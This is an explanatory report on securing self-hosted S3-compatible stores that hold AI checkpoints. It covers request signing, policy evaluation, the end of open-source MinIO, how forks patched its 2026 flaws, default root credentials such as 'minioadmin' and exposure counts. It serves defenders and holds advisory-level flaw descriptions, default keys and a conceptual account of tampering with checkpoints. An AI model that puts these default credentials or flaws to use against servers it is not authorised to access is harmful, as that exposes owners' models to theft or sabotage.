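# Security flaws and exploitation of self-hosted S3-compatible object stores

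## How a self-hosted object store decides who may read a checkpoint

An object store is a server that keeps whole files (objects) in named containers (buckets) and serves them over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Each object has a name, such as `run-a/checkpoint-40/weights`. Amazon calls this name a "key", but it is unrelated to the secret keys that protect the object. The store has no folders, despite the slashes, and groups objects only by a shared beginning of their names, called a prefix. Amazon launched S3, its Simple Storage Service, in 2006, and other servers then adopted its interface. These servers are called S3-compatible because software written for S3 works on them unchanged.

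Many organisations run an S3-compatible store on their own machines and keep AI checkpoints in it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from during or after training, often with the extra state needed to resume training. Anyone who can read a checkpoint has the model, so the store's security depends on the server checking, for every request, which account sent it and whether that account may perform the requested operation.

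### Why checkpoints end up in an object store

Long training runs are often interrupted. Meta reported 419 failures in 54 days when training Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators. From those figures, MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, calculated that a cluster of that size should save a checkpoint about every nine minutes. Copies in the training machines' memory are quick to restore, but *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a power cut to a whole rack can wipe out both a machine's own copy and its neighbour's, leaving only remote storage. The paper names Ceph and S3 among the usual choices for that storage.

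Object stores suit storing checkpoints because they need little coordination. *BatchWeave* (2026) describes how an object appears whole or not at all, and how any authorised client can read or write without going through a central dispatcher. Red Hat's guide to its OpenShift AI platform (2026) adds that a disk volume belongs to one cluster, while a bucket can be reached from all of them. According to *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS uses an S3-compatible interface so that batch jobs under Slurm and containers under Kubernetes have the same access to the same model files.

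Sandia National Laboratories in the United States runs about 30 petabytes of its own S3 storage. *Experience Deploying Containerized GenAI Services at an HPC Center* (2025) explains that Sandia keeps its models there because the file systems on its computing platforms are generally not available from outside, for security reasons, while every platform can reach the S3 store. This is a reasonable choice, but it means that protecting the models depends almost entirely on the check the store makes at each request.

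The three servers that matter most here are MinIO, AIStor and SILO. MinIO is an open-source S3 server aimed at AI and analytics. Its maker stopped maintaining it in 2026 and sells a successor, AIStor. The Pigsty project maintains SILO, a community fork of MinIO.

The Ceph Object Gateway, or RGW, is an HTTP server in front of a Ceph storage cluster, with its own user accounts. It supports both S3 and Swift, the storage interface of the OpenStack cloud software, and clients can use either interface to read data written through the other. An administrator who restricts access only on the S3 side therefore leaves the Swift side unrestricted.

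RustFS is a newer server written in Rust and released under the permissive Apache licence. In mid-2026 its developers still listed running it across several machines as "Under Testing", but by November its documentation covered cluster operations and migration from MinIO. Other organisations use SeaweedFS or Garage.

### One bucket and three identities

A small example shows most of what can go wrong. A bucket named `checkpoints` holds one prefix per training run. Following the layout in Red Hat's guide, the first run's checkpoints are under `run-a/checkpoint-20/`, `run-a/checkpoint-40/` and so on, and its finished model is under `run-a/final/`. Three identities use the bucket.

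- The trainer writes under `run-a/`. It also reads there, because an interrupted job must fetch its last checkpoint to resume.
- The evaluator reads every run in order to test the models, and writes nothing.
- The administrator creates accounts and policies, and holds the root key, the key pair set when the server starts. Policies do not limit it.

Each identity has an access key, which is the public name of the account, and a secret key, which signs its requests.

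### One upload, from the trainer to the disks

Suppose the trainer saves `run-a/checkpoint-40/weights`. Its S3 library never sends the secret key. It sends a signature computed by Signature Version 4 (SigV4), and AWS's *Signature Calculations for the Authorization Header*, from Amazon's cloud division, gives the recipe. The library first puts the request into a fixed form, the canonical request, with these parts in this order:

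```
method             PUT
path               /checkpoints/run-a/checkpoint-40/weights
query parameters   (none here)
headers            names and values, sorted by name
signed headers     the list of header names just used
body hash          SHA-256 of the file
```

The client and server separately build the text used to compute the signature, and a single differing byte gives a different signature. To keep the two versions identical, the format requires header names to be lowercase and in alphabetical order, and it allows only one way to encode each special character.

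The library hashes the canonical request and joins the hash to the time and a scope (date, region and service). The result is the string to sign. The signing key comes from the secret key through a chain of HMAC-SHA256 operations, HMAC being a hash that takes a secret as an extra input:

```
k1          = HMAC("AWS4" + secret key, date)
k2          = HMAC(k1, region)
k3          = HMAC(k2, "s3")
signing key = HMAC(k3, "aws4_request")
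signature   = HMAC(signing key, string to sign)
```

The key-derivation chain limits the damage if only a signing key leaks. A thief can use that key to sign requests for one service in one region for at most seven days, whereas a thief with the secret key can sign requests for anything the account may do until somebody revokes it.

Someone who steals a secret key can produce valid signatures, so they pass every later check that the key's owner would pass. On OpenShift AI, the training software reads the keys from a Kubernetes secret and exposes them to the training containers as environment variables, according to Red Hat's *Configuring model checkpointing for distributed training with Kubeflow Trainer V2*. Any code running in the training job, including a compromised Python package, can normally read them.

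When the request arrives, the server looks up the secret key that belongs to the access key, recomputes the signature and compares it with the one in the request. Because HMAC is symmetric, the server can do this only if it holds the secret key or something derived from it that signs equally well. It therefore cannot store secret keys as one-way hashes, as a website can with passwords. Anyone who can read the server's memory, configuration or account database may obtain credentials that work immediately.

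An S3 server accepts uploads in several formats (in one piece, in signed chunks, in chunks with a trailer, or as an archive to unpack), and the code for each format has to make this comparison. MinIO's code skipped it on some routes for one chunked format, so people without a valid signature could write objects. SILO lists this flaw as CVE-2026-41145 (a CVE number is the public identifier of one software flaw).

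Even a correct signature check covers only what the client signed. Amazon requires the client to sign the host name and all headers that begin with `x-amz-`, except the one that carries the body hash. Signing the body is optional, and a client can send `UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD` in place of the hash. Only encryption in transit then protects the file from tampering. Red Hat's sample code turns off certificate checking for stores with self-signed certificates, such as MinIO, though Red Hat warns against doing this in production. If the body is unsigned and the certificate unchecked, someone on the network path could replace the checkpoint during upload and the signature would still match.

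A client can also put the signature in the query string instead of a header, which makes a presigned URL. Anyone who has the URL can make the one kind of request it was signed for, without any key, until the URL expires.

Some clients have no permanent key. Instead, a person or job logs in through an outside identity provider, and the store's Security Token Service (STS) issues temporary keys with a session token, which the client attaches to each request. The store must verify that the login is genuine, which MinIO failed to do reliably in CVE-2026-33322. Identity providers normally sign login tokens with a private key that only they hold, but MinIO also accepted tokens signed with a secret it shared with the provider, so anyone who knew that secret could forge a token for any user, including administrators.

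Once the server has identified the account, it evaluates the policies that apply before writing. MinIO and SILO use erasure coding to spread each object over many drives. They cut the object into K data shards and compute some parity shards, so that any K shards can rebuild it. With 12 data and 4 parity shards, a write succeeds once 12 drives have confirmed it. With 8 of each, 9 drives must confirm it, one more than half, so the two halves of a split cluster can't each accept a different version. RGW leaves this work to the Ceph cluster behind it.

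The drives usually sit in several machines, so the server that took the request passes shards to the others over the internode interface. A machine that receives an instruction to read or write a file over this interface doesn't evaluate the bucket policy, because the sending server is expected to have checked the request already. An outsider who can reach the interface and satisfy or bypass its own authentication therefore avoids all the access checks described so far. In CVE-2026-42600, a crafted path gave access through one of MinIO's internode functions to files outside the storage drives, elsewhere on the machine.

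### How policies combine

A policy is a JSON document that allows or denies named actions on named buckets or objects. The trainer's could look like this:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::checkpoints/run-a/*" },
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::checkpoints",
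      "Condition": { "StringLike": { "s3:prefix": "run-a/*" } } }
  ]
}
```

The first statement lets the trainer fetch and store objects under its own prefix. The second lets it list object names in the bucket, but only when the request is limited to names that begin with `run-a/`.

AWS (2025) gives the rule for combining policies when several apply to one request. The server refuses the request if any of them contains a matching Deny. If none does, it allows the request only if one of them contains a matching Allow. Requests from the root account don't need an Allow. No policy mentions `run-b/`, so the server refuses when the trainer tries to write there.

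A policy can be attached to a user or a bucket. The trainer's policy above is attached to a user, so it applies to every request that account makes. A bucket policy on `checkpoints` has an extra field, the principal, which specifies the accounts it applies to and can include everyone. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that, within one account, an Allow in either policy is enough to grant access, but a Deny in either overrides it.

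An auditor cannot tell who may read a checkpoint from the user policies alone, because a bucket policy can also grant access. Suppose a colleague once attached a bucket policy that lets everyone read `checkpoints`, to get a demonstration working. The user policies would still look restrictive, with an evaluator who can read and a trainer confined to its run. But someone with no account could download every model, because S3 permits anonymous requests where a policy allows them.

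Because bucket and user policies are evaluated together, a bucket policy that denies deletion to everyone overrides an overly permissive user policy, though it does not restrict the root key. These are Amazon's rules, which self-hosted servers broadly follow but depart from in places.

A server can also misapply a policy that its administrator wrote correctly. Conditions are especially error-prone because the server has to fill in the values it compares, and some of those values come from the client. In August, MinIO (2026) fixed a fault in AIStor where a tag on an object could replace a value that a policy condition was supposed to test. In other cases the server does not check the policy at all. One MinIO upload format unpacks an archive into many objects, and the server should decide whether to allow each one, but under CVE-2026-40344 it did not do this for any of them.

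### What a stolen, altered or lost checkpoint costs

The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters fill 140 GB at 2 bytes each. A checkpoint that can resume training is much larger because it also stores the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights. For Adam, the usual optimizer, Han and colleagues count another 12 bytes per parameter, which hold a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages of its gradients. The total is 14 bytes per parameter, or 980 GB. *LLMTailor* (2026) also puts such a checkpoint at at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. MLCommons uses 912 GB for a model of this size in its benchmark, probably because it counts in binary gigabytes, since 980 billion bytes are about 913 binary gigabytes.

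A thief doesn't need the optimizer state, because the weights alone are enough to run or fine-tune the model. At 10 gigabits a second, the 140 GB of weights take 112 seconds to copy, and the full checkpoint takes about 13 minutes. Real transfers are often slower. At 479 megabytes a second, the best download speed in Red Hat's internal benchmarks, copying the weights would take nearly five minutes. Transfers can also be faster, since Sandia's servers in Albuquerque have a combined bandwidth of 400 gigabits a second. At any of these speeds, an alarm that a person reads the next morning comes too late to stop the theft. Red Hat's software also never deletes old checkpoints from the bucket, so a thief can have many to choose from.

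Theft needs only the right to read. Tampering needs the right to write, and it can do harm in two quite different ways.

An intruder who can write to `checkpoints` could use a malicious checkpoint to get from the storage server into the GPU cluster. PyTorch, the most widely used training library, has traditionally saved checkpoints in Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can call arbitrary functions, so a malicious file can run commands on the machine that loads it. PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025, made a restricted loading mode the default, but programs can still switch it off. In version 2.5.1 and earlier, a crafted file could run code even in restricted mode, according to PyTorch's 2025 advisory for CVE-2025-32434.

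The other way is to change the model. An intruder downloads a checkpoint, trains it a little further on examples they choose, and uploads it under the same name. A safe file format doesn't prevent this, because the altered file is still a valid checkpoint, with different weights. Software may also load the file before anyone inspects it. Red Hat's software automatically finds the latest valid checkpoint in the bucket, downloads it and resumes training. "Valid" here probably means only that the file is complete and readable.

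A checkpoint is lost if it is deleted, overwritten, or damaged so that the object is still in place but unreadable. The harm depends on how soon the training run next fails. At the Llama 3 rate of nearly eight failures a day, a run that had lost its stored checkpoints would need a checkpoint within about three hours on average. It might then recover from copies in memory, but not after a rack failure.

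For the three identities of the example, a stolen key means the following.

| Stolen key | Theft | Tampering | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | `run-a` | `run-a` | `run-a`, by overwriting |
| Evaluator | every run | none | none |
| Administrator | every run | every run | every run |

The evaluator's read-only key exposes more models to theft than the trainer's key does. People tend to underrate this risk because read-only access sounds harmless.

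### Reading a flaw's number and score

OSV's *CVE-2026-54330* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in how Ceph RGW handled presigned URLs. The gateway checked the headers listed in the signature but also obeyed any extra, unsigned `x-amz-` headers. Someone with a link for one upload could therefore add headers to do things the link's author had not authorized. Versions 19.2.6 and 20.2.4 fix the flaw.

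The entry gives a CVSS severity score of 8.1 out of 10, which counts as high; critical begins at 9.0. The letter codes listed with the score show that an attacker can exploit this flaw over the network (AV:N), without special difficulty (AC:L), with a small amount of existing access (PR:L), in this case the link, and without help from a victim (UI:N). The last three codes rate the damage to confidentiality (C), which for a checkpoint means theft, as high, to integrity (I), or tampering, as high, and to availability (A), or loss, as none. These three ratings are often more useful than the overall score, and a team that mainly fears a stolen model should check C first.

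CVSS does not measure whether anyone is using a flaw or whether a particular store is exposed to it. A site that never issues presigned URLs has little to fear from this flaw, whatever its score. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps the KEV catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which includes the MinIO credential leak of 2023. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is weaker evidence that nobody has exploited it, since an intruder who copies a model with a valid signature may leave no trace that anyone would report.

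## Finding out which server is running and whether it still gets fixes

A published fix helps only if it exists for the build a server is running. For Ceph, comparing two version numbers is mostly enough to tell whether a server has the fix. MinIO takes more work because at least four organisations now distribute builds of the same code, and they fixed the flaws of 2026 on different dates. MinIO's own last open-source release contains none of those fixes. Anyone securing a store therefore has to list every server, check its exact release, and find out who issues fixes for that build.

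### Listing the stores, including the ones nobody chose

People tend to miss object stores that were installed as part of other software, though they usually know about the one that holds the checkpoints. MinIO is a single program with few dependencies, and InfoQ (2025) noted that it runs behind many Kubernetes clusters, hosted services and data lakes.

Someone who installs a tool that bundles MinIO may not realize they are running an object store. One such tool is Testkube, which runs tests on Kubernetes. Its documentation includes *minio-2025.10_linux_arm64*, a vulnerability scan of a MinIO image with 426 packages, in which the server is at `/opt/bitnami/common/bin/minio`. The scan found two critical and seven high-severity flaws in MinIO alone, and it lists the forged-login flaw CVE-2026-33322 as "Not Fixed".

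A search should therefore cover container images and their software bills of materials (SBOMs) as well as running servers. In an SBOM, the name to look for is `github.com/minio/minio`. On the network, both MinIO and SILO answer health checks under `/minio/health/`, because SILO kept those paths for compatibility. A reply therefore shows that MinIO or a descendant is running, but not which one. RGW and RustFS need separate searches.

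### Reading the exact release

On a MinIO server, an administrator can run `mc admin info`, which prints the release of each node. SILO's version of the tool is called `mcli`. According to SILO's *Posts*, the fork's collected essays, the original `mc` could report success in JSON mode even when the server had refused access, so an inventory script should check the output for a release name. On Ceph, `ceph versions` counts the running daemons by version, so a gateway that missed an upgrade is easy to spot.

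The same MinIO code can appear under several version formats:

| Version as displayed | What it is |
|---|---|
| `RELEASE.2025-10-15T17-29-55Z` | MinIO's last open-source release |
| `0.0.0-20251015172955-9e49d5e7a648` | the same release, as a scanner lists it |
| `0.20251015.172955` | the same release, packaged by Chainguard |
| `RELEASE.2026-04-11T03-20-12Z` | an AIStor release |
| `RELEASE.2026-11-12T00-00-00Z` | a SILO release |
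| `0.20260604.005411-r0` | a later Chainguard package |

Chainguard sells hardened container images. The long format in the second row combines the time of a code change with the first digits of its identifier. Here, the time matches the release name to the second.

The container image's origin is better evidence of who made a server than its release name or program name. `quay.io/minio/aistor/minio` is AIStor, `pgsty/silo` is SILO, and `cgr.dev/chainguard/minio` is Chainguard's build. A release name alone doesn't identify the maker because AIStor and SILO both use MinIO's old naming style. Most SILO releases carry a time of midnight, but its release of 3 September 2026 ends in `T13-18-01Z`, so the time isn't a reliable way to tell them apart. The program name is also ambiguous because MinIO calls the AIStor program `minio` too.

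A MinIO server compiled by hand may report only a placeholder for its version. Because MinIO is written in Go, running `go version -m` on the program file shows which version of the source code it was built from.

### How open-source MinIO ended

MinIO cut back its free edition in stages during 2025. In May it removed most management features from the web interface, according to It's FOSS's *MinIO Is Done With Open Source, What Are Your Options?*. In October it stopped publishing ready-made programs and container images and provided only source code. The last open-source release, `RELEASE.2025-10-15T17-29-55Z`, fixed CVE-2025-62506, a serious flaw that let a user with few rights gain more. Anyone who relied on MinIO's own images did not get that fix unless they compiled the release themselves.

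On 3 December 2025, MinIO's co-founder Harshavardhana edited the project's front page to declare "maintenance mode". The company would add no features and would consider security fixes case by case. It archived the repository in mid-February 2026, making it read-only, then briefly reopened it before archiving it again on 25 April. Nine code changes made in the months after the October release never made it into an open-source release.

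MinIO gives no reason for stopping on that front page. It says that the AGPL licence obliges nobody to support or maintain the code, that support was always on a "best-effort" basis, and that production users who want a contract should buy AIStor. It had explained its 2021 switch to the AGPL as a defence against cloud providers that resold its work.

Mangla Ram Choudhary, a software engineer whom InfoQ quoted in December, complained that the change came with no announcement or migration guidance. MinIO's 2026 advisories partly address the second complaint by linking to instructions for moving from the community edition to AIStor. SILO's lead maintainer blames MinIO's investors, who had put in $126 million at a valuation above $1 billion and needed paying customers. That is his inference, and he maintains a competing build. He also found that in April 2026 the project's security file still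 included a promise to "always provide security updates for the latest release".

Almost everyone who writes about this episode maintains or sells one of the alternatives, so their release dates and fix records are more useful than their opinions of each other's software.

### Seven flaws since the last open-source release

MinIO has disclosed seven numbered flaws in the open-source server since October 2025. It fixed them only in AIStor, so the October release and all earlier ones have no patch from MinIO. The dates below, all in 2026, come from the names of the fixed releases.

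| Flaw | What an attacker can do | Fixed in AIStor | Fixed in SILO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33322 | log in as anyone, using a secret shared with the login provider | 17 March | 17 April |
| CVE-2026-33419 | discover names in a company directory (LDAP) and guess passwords without limit | yes | 17 April, completed 18 June |
| CVE-2026-34204 | make objects permanently unreadable | 26 March | 17 April |
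| CVE-2026-39414 | exhaust the server's memory with one request | yes | 17 April, completed 18 June |
| CVE-2026-40344 | write objects through an archive upload, without a secret key | 11 April | 17 April |
| CVE-2026-41145 | write objects through a chunked upload, without a secret key | 11 April | 17 April |
| CVE-2026-42600 | read files outside the storage drives, with internode access | 14 April | 18 June |

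The SILO dates come from SILO's *Security*, the fork's list of advisories and releases. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-42600*, includes a CISA assessment from 15 May 2026 that found no exploitation of that flaw. As with the KEV catalogue, this is weak evidence of safety.

No AIStor server should stop at the April releases, since MinIO fixed the policy-condition fault described earlier only in August.

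The October release also has flaws that these seven CVE numbers don't cover. By late October 2026, SILO had published 18 further security fixes without CVE numbers, under its own labels beginning `SN-2026-`. It added six more on 12 November, including one for a flaw it rated critical, which could let a bulk deletion extend to another bucket. SILO traces at least two of those six to code it inherited from MinIO. A scanner that relies on CVE numbers will not report any of these flaws. AIStor descends from the same code, so its customers have good reason to ask MinIO which of these flaws it has.

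### The fix that looks like a community release

*CVE-2026-41145 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), dates the flaw to a May 2023 release and lists every later version "prior to RELEASE.2026-04-11T03-20-12Z" as affected. That April release doesn't exist as open-source software, though an administrator running the October 2025 release would naturally look for it. The entry mentions AIStor only towards the end of a long paragraph. The NVD description of CVE-2026-33322, as reproduced in Snyk's *Improper Authentication Affecting minio package* (2026), doesn't mention AIStor.

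The administrator might then follow MinIO's front page, which still recommends compiling the latest source to get security updates, but the compiled server would still be vulnerable. GCVE's *GHSA-9C4Q-HQ6P-C237* (2026) reproduces MinIO's advisory together with the version data that scanners use. That data lists no fixed version, and its last affected version is a code change of 12 February 2026, just before MinIO first archived the repository. OSV's *GHSA-3rh2-v3gr-35p9* (2026) gives the same last affected version for CVE-2026-34204. The version data is therefore correct in these records, although the advisory text beside it is misleading.

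Comparing release dates does not reliably show whether a fork has a fix. AIStor fixed CVE-2026-42600 on 14 April, but SILO's 17 April release still had the flaw. SILO did not remove the vulnerable function until 18 June.

The same thing happens with Chainguard's packages. AIStor fixed CVE-2026-41145 on 11 April. Snyk lists `0.20260520.234452-r0` as the first fixed package in Wolfi, the Linux distribution from which Chainguard builds its images. A package dated 4 May would be newer than the AIStor fix but would still let people write objects without a secret key.

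Advisories can misidentify the last open-source release. Fluid Attacks' *Lack of data validation*, a copy of the advisory for CVE-2026-42600, gives the final release as that of 7 September 2025, which was probably the last one MinIO published as a prebuilt binary. Someone running the October release could read the affected range and conclude that their server is unaffected, but SILO found the flaw in that release's code.

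The structured data can also miss vulnerable builds that a team makes from its own copy of the source. If the team changes one line in March 2026, its build carries a date after the last affected version, so a scanner could report it as clean even though nobody has patched it. The team has to check for the fixes itself.

The safe rule is to check each build against its maker's advisories. AIStor release names apply only to AIStor, and Chainguard package numbers apply only to Chainguard's packages. MinIO's own open-source code has no patched release.

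### The opposite error: a patched fork that scanners flag

SILO's source code still uses the name `github.com/minio/minio`, so that existing software does not have to be changed to use it. Scanners therefore check SILO against MinIO's advisories. Many of these set no upper limit on the affected versions, so scanners often flag SILO for every past MinIO flaw, the project reports, including ones it fixed months ago.

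It is better to check each finding separately than to have the scanner ignore everything under that module name, which would also hide the next real flaw. A team can look up the finding's number in SILO's advisory list and compare the first fixed release with the one it is running. For CVE-2026-41145, the list gives both the release, 17 April, and the code change, `f444b6f37`, so a cautious team can read the fix. Any exception the team then records should apply only to that flaw and that release.

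Some vendors supply machine-readable statements, called VEX, that list which known flaws do not affect an image. These save work, but they are the vendor's own assessment.

### Choosing who will issue the fixes

An organisation still on open-source MinIO can switch to a patched build of the same code from another supplier, or move to a different server. Switching builds is much quicker. If the store holds valuable checkpoints, it makes sense to do that now, even if the organisation plans to leave MinIO later, because copying petabytes to another system can take a long time and the old server stays exposed throughout.

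AIStor gets MinIO's own fixes, usually before other versions do. Its fix for the forged-login flaw came out on 17 March, a week before the public disclosure, while SILO users had to wait until 17 April. AIStor's free edition is "standalone", so it can't run as a cluster across machines. The distributed edition needs a paid licence, so most large checkpoint stores would have to pay. SILO's maintainer puts the starting price at about $100,000 a year for 400 tebibytes, which would hold roughly 450 full checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter model. That estimate comes from a competitor and is less reliable than a quote. AIStor is also proprietary, and its customers depend on the company that closed MinIO's free edition.

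SILO is the easiest replacement for MinIO on most existing clusters. It reads MinIO's drives without converting them, and its documentation describes the change as swapping one program or image for another. All nodes have to change together because SILO does not support clusters that mix its servers with MinIO's. Some of its newer account records also prevent a gradual return to older versions, so operators should have a tested backup of the configuration and accounts before they switch.

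The main doubt about SILO is who maintains it. One lead maintainer runs it as part of Pigsty, a PostgreSQL distribution that uses MinIO for backups, and he relies heavily on AI coding agents. For the April fixes, OpenAI's Codex drafted each patch and Anthropic's Claude Code checked it for flaws. Codex then had to revise the patch or explain in writing why it disagreed, and the two continued until they agreed. The agents also wrote tests. The maintainer wrote none of the code himself, but he read the result and decided whether to merge it.

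The results so far are fairly good. The project counts 604 code changes between MinIO's last release and 26 October 2026, but that total includes tests, packaging and documentation and is weak evidence of quality. The fix record is better evidence. SILO repaired six of the seven flaws by 17 April, within a week of AIStor's fixes for the two upload flaws. But two of the six repairs were incomplete and needed further work until June, and the seventh flaw stayed open for about two months after AIStor closed it. The steady stream of `SN-2026-` advisories shows that somebody is examining the code closely, but also that the inherited code still had serious faults a year after the fork began.

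SILO's *Security Policy* offers fixes on a best-effort basis with no guaranteed response time. It also recommends the server release of 26 October, which predates the critical fix of 12 November. As of early December 2026, administrators should run at least `RELEASE.2026-11-12T00-00-00Z` and check the advisory list, rather than the policy page, for anything newer. Kubernetes users should also check which release the project's Helm chart (a template for installing the server) selects, because in late October it still installed a September release by default.

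Chainguard maintains its own fork of MinIO under a programme for abandoned projects. Chainguard's *Fork yeah* says the fork will get no new features and its source code will stay free, but only paying customers will get the continuously maintained image. Chainguard's *minio* page also offers a free image, but only the newest build is available without an account manager, and specific older versions must be requested. An organisation using the free image should record its digest, a hash of the contents, because the label `latest` can later point to a different build.

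Chainguard has fixed the most dangerous flaws more slowly than SILO. Its fixed package for the forged-login flaw is dated 4 June, 72 days after disclosure, and Snyk lists the same date for the archive-upload fix. Variants of the package have separate fix dates. Chainguard's *CGA-66p2-7424-pr57* (2026), for example, records a 4 May fix for CVE-2026-34204 in a compatibility version. OSV's *CGA-377p-pc48-wjx8* (2026) shows that Chainguard was still rebuilding the package in August, when it repaired a fault in Go's standard library.

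Docker entered the same business in August. Docker's *MinIO End of Life* (2026) offers a paid image and promises patches for critical and high-severity flaws within 14 days, for up to five years. This promise is firmer than those behind SILO or Chainguard's free image, but it is too recent to have much of a track record. The announcement lists only three choices for MinIO users (a commercial replacement, patching MinIO themselves, or paying a vendor) and omits the free forks.

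Ceph suits an organisation that wants a maintained open-source server and has people to run it. In December 2025 the SILO maintainer called it "arguably the best choice for enterprises", but also brutally complex. Moving to it requires copying every object and rebuilding accounts and policies on its gateway, RGW. Ceph also has its own flaws. As of August 2026, a gateway needed at least version 19.2.6 or 20.2.4, depending on its release line, to be free of the presigned-URL flaw.

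The text of OSV's entry for Ceph covers versions "prior to 20.2.4 and 19.2.6", which on a plain reading includes the 18 series, but the entry's structured data starts at 19.0.0. A scanner may therefore not flag an 18.x gateway. The entry lists no fix for that series, so an administrator who still runs it should plan an upgrade even if a scanner reports nothing.

RustFS is aimed most directly at MinIO's users. When the SILO maintainer tried it in December 2025, it ran, but MinIO's administration command didn't work with it and he could not install detailed access policies. It's FOSS still described it as alpha software after MinIO's second archiving in April. The documentation of November 2026 covers clusters and migration, so those verdicts are out of date on features. But the code is still young, and few people have attacked or audited it for long. The SILO maintainer is also reasonably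 worried that the company controlling the project could change its licence, as MinIO did, because it requires contributors to assign their copyright to it. He also cites accusations that AI models produced when he asked them to audit the project, and these deserve much less weight.

It's FOSS considers SeaweedFS the closest open-source replacement for MinIO. SeaweedFS is ready for production but needs a separate database for its metadata. It is particularly good with billions of small files, though a checkpoint store doesn't mostly hold small files. Garage is lightweight and works well across several small sites, but in December 2025 it lacked object versioning and S3-style access policies. A checkpoint store that depends on either feature would lose protection by moving to Garage, even if Garage's developers fix bugs promptly.

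## Removing default root keys and public exposure

The installation guides for several servers include the default administrator password. Unless the operator changes it, anyone who has read the guide can log in, even if the server is fully patched. A scanner that compares version numbers won't detect this, because the fault is in the configuration.

### Why MinIO starts with a password everyone knows

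According to MinIO's *User Management*, policies do not apply to the root user, whichever login system the deployment uses. An intruder with the root key can read and delete every run, and can also create more accounts to regain access later.

The server needs a root account because somebody has to create the first ordinary user, and the machines of an AIStor cluster also use the root key to authenticate to each other. The administrator sets the key in two environment variables, `MINIO_ROOT_USER` for the access key and `MINIO_ROOT_PASSWORD` for the secret key. MinIO's *Root Access Settings* warns that if either is missing, the server uses `minioadmin` in its place and starts anyway. An administrator who sets only a strong password therefore still has a root user named `minioadmin`. The defaults are probably there for convenience, since they let a newcomer start a server with one command and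 log in at once.

A server in this state logs a warning when it starts. In the example log on ArchWiki, the handbook of the Arch Linux distribution, the server listens on a local network address as well as on the machine itself, and its web console uses a randomly assigned port, 43831. A firewall rule that blocks only the usual console port, 9001, would not block access to this console.

MinIO's sample command for trying the server in a container publishes ports 9000 and 9001 and sets no root key, so the server uses a publicly known default. Docker publishes ports on all of the host's addresses unless the command specifies one. If the host has a public address and no firewall in front of it, anyone on the internet can reach the store and log in with the default key.

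### The defaults of other servers and bundles

| Server | If nobody configures a key |
|---|---|
| MinIO, AIStor, SILO | `minioadmin` / `minioadmin` |
| RustFS | `rustfsadmin` / `rustfsadmin` |
| SeaweedFS | no key needed, and every S3 operation allowed |
| Ceph RGW | no S3 account until an administrator creates one |

The RustFS container prints a warning and starts with the default root key, much as MinIO does. A cluster is safer in one respect, because its nodes can't authenticate to each other until the administrator sets a proper key or a separate internode secret. RustFS normally derives the internode secret from the root key, but according to its *Credential Management* page, it won't derive one from the default `rustfsadmin`, because anyone on the network could then compute it.

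RustFS also accepts MinIO's variable names to make migration easier. A configuration file that set both MinIO values to `minioadmin` would carry them over to the new server. RustFS describes its warning only for `rustfsadmin`, so the old default might not trigger it.

SeaweedFS has the most permissive default. With no credentials configured, it runs in what SeaweedFS's *S3 Credentials* calls "Allow-All Mode", in which anyone who can reach the port can read, replace or delete every object. Adding the first identity turns on authentication, which stays on even if all identities are later removed. The server reads identities from the file given with `-s3.config` (or `-config`) but, according to SeaweedFS's configuration guide, ignores those in the file given with `-iam.config`. An administrator who defines accounts only in the second file could therefore leave the server open.

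Copied example configurations cause a similar problem. A SeaweedFS sample file gives full rights to the example key pair from Amazon's documentation and adds an anonymous identity with read access. The setup guide for Apache Doris, an analytics database, gives the same Amazon example key the Admin right on SeaweedFS. A server configured from either example still checks signatures, but the secret it uses to check them is public.

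Ceph generates a random key pair for each new gateway user, but `vstart.sh`, the script Ceph developers use to start a throwaway cluster, creates an S3 test user whose fixed key is in the source code. A cluster started this way is unsafe for real checkpoints while the test user remains.

Machine-learning packages often include an object store with a preset key. Kubeflow Pipelines, which runs training workflows on Kubernetes, long shipped MinIO with the pair `minio` and `minio123`. The standard Docker Compose file for Milvus, a vector database, used `minioadmin` for both values. MLflow, which records training runs, is often installed from example files that include a MinIO server, and these should also be checked. TU Wien's *Storage Service* documents a bundled SeaweedFS with `seaweedfsadmin` as both name and password. The current values are in the package's Compose file or Kubernetes secret.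 The application normally has its own copy of the key, so changing the key only on the server will cut the application off from its files.

Instructions can also leave users with a default key by not telling them to set their own. GitLab's *Updated docs reference to MinIO* corrected a guide to its job runner that had people start MinIO without setting administrator credentials.

### How many stores are exposed

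There is no good count of self-hosted stores that accept a default key. The published scans count MinIO servers that anyone can reach, and some of those may have strong keys.

In September 2023 the security firm Security Joes reported 52,125 MinIO instances on the public internet and confirmed that about 38% ran a version without the flaws then under attack, according to HKCERT's *Hackers exploit MinIO storage system to breach corporate networks*. The security writer Paganini noted that the instance count came from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. The remaining 62% were not necessarily all vulnerable, since many may not have revealed their version.

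The security-rating company Bitsight published results from a later scan on undated pages. Its *MinIO Console Global Footprint* lists 14,532 consoles in China, or 38.65% of the total, which implies about 37,600 worldwide. Its page for all MinIO products implies about 42,900. The two pages must come from different snapshots, because the first lists 3,935 consoles in Germany while the second lists only 3,312 MinIO products of any kind there. The evidence therefore supports only a rough estimate of tens of thousands.

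Volunteers at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure had the same difficulty when they began scanning for MinIO servers with one of the 2023 flaws, planning to notify the owners. They closed the case after two months because they had found no good way to recognise a vulnerable server from outside (van der Horst, 2023, *DIVD-2023-00037*). Counting servers that accept default logins would be technically easier, but it requires logging in to strangers' servers, which may be why nobody seems to have published a count for MinIO.

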